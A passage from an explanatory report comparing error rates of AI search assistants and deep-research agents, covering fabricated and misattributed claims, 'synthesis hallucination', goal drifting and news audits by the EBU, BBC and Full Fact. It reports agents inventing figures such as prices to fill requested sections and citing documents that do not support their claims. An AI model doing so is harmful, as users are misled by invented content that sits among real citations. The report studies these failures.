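| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
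| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not measured | not measured |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Depending on the agent, 22% to 32% of claims were fabricated or misattributed. It would be unfair to compare these rates with OpenAI's much lower ones for GPT-5 with browsing. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 requests because two other agents had done especially badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

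"Fabricated" is also a misleading label for some of these claims. It applies to any claim the recorded documents don't support, so a true statement the model learned in training would count. The record comes from what each company's website displays, and an agent may have read pages that the display left out. The checking software was 95.2% accurate on one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% on another, which is a lot of error when the rates being measured are around 10% to 15%.

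Misattribution makes up about half of the total for most of the agents. In these cases, the agent had found a document that supported the claim but cited a different one. A reader who followed the link would find no support for the claim, even though it might be true. This error is specific to systems that use sources, as are the legal tools' misdescriptions of cases.

Agents also overlooked relevant evidence they had found. Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved text by meaning, ranked the groups by relevance to the request, and penalised agents for skipping highly ranked groups while using lower ones. On a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, Salesforce's agent scored 0.10 and Grok's 0.48.

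Zhan and colleagues name the spread of early errors as a main cause of failure, but at most 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier hallucination. Such spread would be strong evidence of a fault specific to repeated search, because an agent can search for more about something it made up. The rate may understate the damage, since a single bad step near the start can ruin much of a report, but that doesn't show that such steps are common.

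In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use agents' step-by-step records to classify their errors. In "synthesis hallucination", the agent finds too little evidence but still fills in the report, often from what the model learned in training, because the requested structure calls for it. For example, an agent asked for a market report with a section on prices may invent some if it finds none. A model answering without search also writes something plausible instead of leaving a gap, for much the same reason, but the search agent's invented figures appear among real citations.

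"Goal drifting" is the closest thing in their list to off-topic material. As retrieved text piles up, the agent focuses more on side details, and the report moves away from what the user asked for. Earlier turns of a conversation can affect an answer in a similar way, but an agent collects the distracting text itself. It can also cause the problem with a bad search. Some agents, for example, entered their own internal thoughts or instructions as search queries.

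Zhan and colleagues found that agents strayed in 0.4% to 3.9% of steps, which suggests that they seldom plan to look for the wrong thing. Agents more often left out part of the request, never addressing 4% to 28% of its parts, as when one ignored the word "full-time" in a search for jobs. Neither figure measures how much off-topic material ends up in the final report. An agent can plan every step correctly and still include a paragraph on another subject because a page it retrieved contained one.

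### Assistants in public use

Audits of public assistants measure what users receive. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists from the broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the EBU and BBC's accompanying guide.

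The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Counting minor problems too, 81% of answers had some problem, according to ASIS International.

The 45% could include accurate answers that lack a source, so it isn't a rate of false answers, though it is often quoted as one. The 20% covers outdated information as well as invented details, so the rate of confabulation must be lower, but the headline figures don't show by how much.

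Gemini's results show how much sourcing problems contribute to the total. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. It had significant sourcing problems in 72%, compared with fewer than 25% for the other assistants. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round, which the BBC ran on its own news, to 37% in this one.

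*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports a smaller but more recent test. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

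Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. The errors were often about time or place. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. One model failed to give a coherent answer. Full Fact doesn't give an overall error rate, and 22 questions would be too few to establish a general one.

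An earlier, less reassuring analysis by Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave false information about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had published articles correcting them. So a correct page on the web doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The chatbot may not have searched for the page, may have found something else, or may have read it and still got the answer wrong.

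Audits like these can't separate those explanations unless the auditors also ask the same model the same questions with search off. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate may have found an old page or relied on old training data. Without search, it would probably give the old rate every time, so search could be the reason it is sometimes right, even if search also makes its answers change.

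Even a test with search off would need care for news, because the model can't know what happened after its training. It can only decline or guess, and an audit that counted both as failures would make search look better than it is. A useful third condition would be to give the model the correct article. This would help separate search errors, which should disappear, from errors in reading the article and writing the answer, which would remain.

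### Each fault in each condition

The figures in this table come from different models, questions and definitions, so reading across a row doesn't show the effect of adding more retrieval.

| Fault | Closed-book | Correct document supplied | Automatic retrieval | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, including confabulation | GPT-5: 1.1% to 3.7% on OpenAI's tests | 3% to 25% of answers wrong in Joren and colleagues' difficult cases | Fewer than 20% of answers made worse; no separate rate for invention | GPT-5 with browsing: 0.7% to 1.0% on the same tests |
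| Claims that the sources don't support | Cannot occur without a source text | FACTS Grounding tests this directly | Part of the 17% to 33% of answers that failed in three legal tools | 22% to 32% of claims in a test chosen to be hard |
| Off-topic material | Occurs, but no rate for factual questions | **Evidence missing** | More than half of the references from two research tools failed a crude relevance test; **no rate for answers** | 0.4% to 3.9% of planned steps strayed; **no rate for final reports** |

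The row for off-topic material has no comparison of the same model with and without retrieval. Passages on the wrong subject do get into answers, as when Lexis+ AI gave a tax court deadline in response to a bankruptcy question. But retrieval could also keep an answer on topic by giving the model relevant text to work from. Researchers could test this by running the same questions with search on and off and using a relevance score like the one Daitx and Amar used, but they would also need to count the unrelated passages by hand.
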